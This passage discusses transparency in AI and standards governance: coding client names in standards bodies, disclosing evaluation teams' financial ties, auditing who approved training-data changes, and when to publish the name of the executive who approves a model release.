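The consultant's clients may object that their contracts are confidential. A standards body could replace each client's name with a code, so that readers would notice if "client 14" was paying three consultants. But in the earlier example of a 20-person working group, the firm had three consultants and four members who were openly its employees, and a code would hide the connection between them. The standards body could therefore also publish the largest share of the group that any one company employs or pays, which in that example is seven of 20. According to the European Ombudsman's file on the inquiry, Corporate Europe Observatory's argument was about the public interest in experts'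 affiliations, so publishing the codes and this share would meet most of its demand without naming anyone.

Disclosure of an evaluation team's ties should cover current shares and grants as well as past jobs. If the organisation has only two testers, even publishing totals will identify them. The developer could then publish the organisation's name and funding and give the rest to the regulator. The public depends most on the regulator in this case, because there is the most reason both to protect the testers and to worry about who they are.

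There is the least reason to publish the engineer's name, because outsiders would learn little from it about her independence. Her identity could still matter for deciding who is responsible if she skipped a safety filter, whether on her own or because a manager told her to. An auditor could pick 20 changes to the training data and ask the developer to show who requested and approved each one. If the developer could do so for only 12, the auditor could publish that number without naming anybody. The law would also need to let the regulator decide when an investigator may see the names. Otherwise, the developer could withhold them by denying that an incident had happened.

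Publishing the approver's title without her name would rarely protect her much, because most companies have only one chief technology officer and show her photograph online. Anonymity would do more to protect a less prominent vice-president. Evidence from auditing is mixed on whether naming people publicly makes them more careful, so the main reason to name either of them is to show who made the decision. The company could give the regulator the approver's name when it appoints her and publish it at launch, when threatening her can no longer stop the release. If she qualifies for an exemption, the company should still publish the decision, the testers' recommendation and any decision by the chief executive to overrule her.
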